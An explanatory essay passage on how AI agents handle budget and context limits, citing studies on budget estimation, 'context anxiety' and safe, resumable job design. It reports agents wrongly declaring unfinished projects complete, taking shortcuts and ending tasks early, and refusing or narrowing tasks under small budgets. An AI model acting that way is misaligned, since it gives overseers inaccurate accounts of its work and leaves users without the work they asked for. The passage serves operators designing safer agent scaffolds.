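Whoever takes over also needs to know what remains undone. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, ericfode's summary of Anthropic's work, reports that some agents ran out of context halfway through a feature and left broken, undocumented code. Later agents saw the partial progress and wrongly declared the project finished. A handover should therefore list the unfinished steps, and the recipient should check it against the data, because it is only the agent's account.

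An agent can hand over to a person only if someone has the authority to act. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and related documents and found that the companies say they can pause or restrict a model but don't name a role responsible for doing so. The companies may have assigned the job internally. The operator of a shop that closes overnight needs to know whom the system will call if the agent reaches a limit at three in the morning.

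### Whether models use budget information well

Gao and Peng's turn reminders suggest that models can use information about their remaining budget, at least in some settings. Smaller models seem to benefit less. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that untrained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters struggled to succeed within a budget even when told the total and remaining budget. It also cites research in which this information helped large search agents when developers combined it with planning and checking strategies.

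An agent needs to know how much budget is left and judge how much more the task will need. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this judgment in *BAGEN*, using five models on box-pushing puzzles, information searches, software repairs and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded complete runs, then replayed them and, at every turn, asked the same model to estimate a range for how much more budget the task would need. The model could also declare the task impossible.

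In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the remaining cost more often than they overestimated it. GPT-5.2 Instant gave the most accurate ranges for software repairs, but they contained the true remaining cost only 44.3% of the time. In runs that failed, the models still rated the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They mostly identified failure in the last fifth of the run, which would often be too late to undo a migration.

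If a scaffold had stopped each run the first time the model called the task impossible, it would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These savings are surprisingly large given how late the models usually recognized failure, possibly because the rule stops a run at the first "impossible", even if the model would have reversed that judgment a turn later. The savings varied by setting and were close to zero for searches, which usually ended within a few turns.

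Some models also misjudge how much context they have left. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, noticed this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. According to fischerafael's *The model that learned to worry*, the model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left, and it took shortcuts and wrapped up tasks early as it approached what it believed was the end of its context.

Anthropic calls this behavior context anxiety. In Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that summarizing the older context wasn't enough to correct the behavior, so it started fresh agents with a structured handover instead. *Lost in Context*, a 2026 ICML paper, found that models often give up on long tasks they have the skills to complete, and that they can learn not to. None of these accounts measures how often a model near a limit falsely reports that it has finished.

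A scaffold can correct a model's mistake about the remaining budget by showing the model an exact count. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes such a countdown for several Claude models. The budget is advisory, and Claude may exceed it when stopping mid-action would be more disruptive than finishing. This is sensible in the middle of a migration, but it means the countdown can't replace a hard limit. Anthropic suggests adding a cap on the length of each response, but the operator still needs a limit on the whole run.

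A countdown can also make an agent stop too soon. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for several hours of coding, Claude may refuse the task, reduce its scope or stop with a partial result. For the migration, refusing before the first batch would be the best of these outcomes. Developers can also make Claude stop early by accident if their program resends the whole conversation every turn and also lowers the remaining budget itself, which makes the countdown fall too quickly.

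### Making a stop harmless

Models are poor at judging how much work remains, so a job is safer if stopping at any point does little damage. In the migration, the agent could write the prices in cents to a new column and leave the dollar prices unchanged. If the run stopped after batch 60, the old software would still work and the shop could reopen at once. Restarting would also be safe, because the agent would calculate every price from the original dollar prices. The switch to the new software, the only step that affects customers, would come last.

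Another solution is a database transaction, which applies a group of changes either completely or not at all. If all 100 batches belong to one transaction and a kill interrupts it, the database discards all the changes. But a long transaction can block other programs from using the same data. Transactions also cover only the database, so they can't undo an email or a payment.

Some jobs cause harm if they stop partway. If an agent emailing 1,000 customers about a recall stops after 600, it can't take back the messages it sent, and 400 people are left without a warning. The agent can do the reversible work first, such as drafting the messages and checking the addresses. Before the first email goes out, the scaffold should confirm that the remaining budget covers all 1,000. It should also log each delivery, as a resumable workflow does, so that a later run can send only the missing messages.
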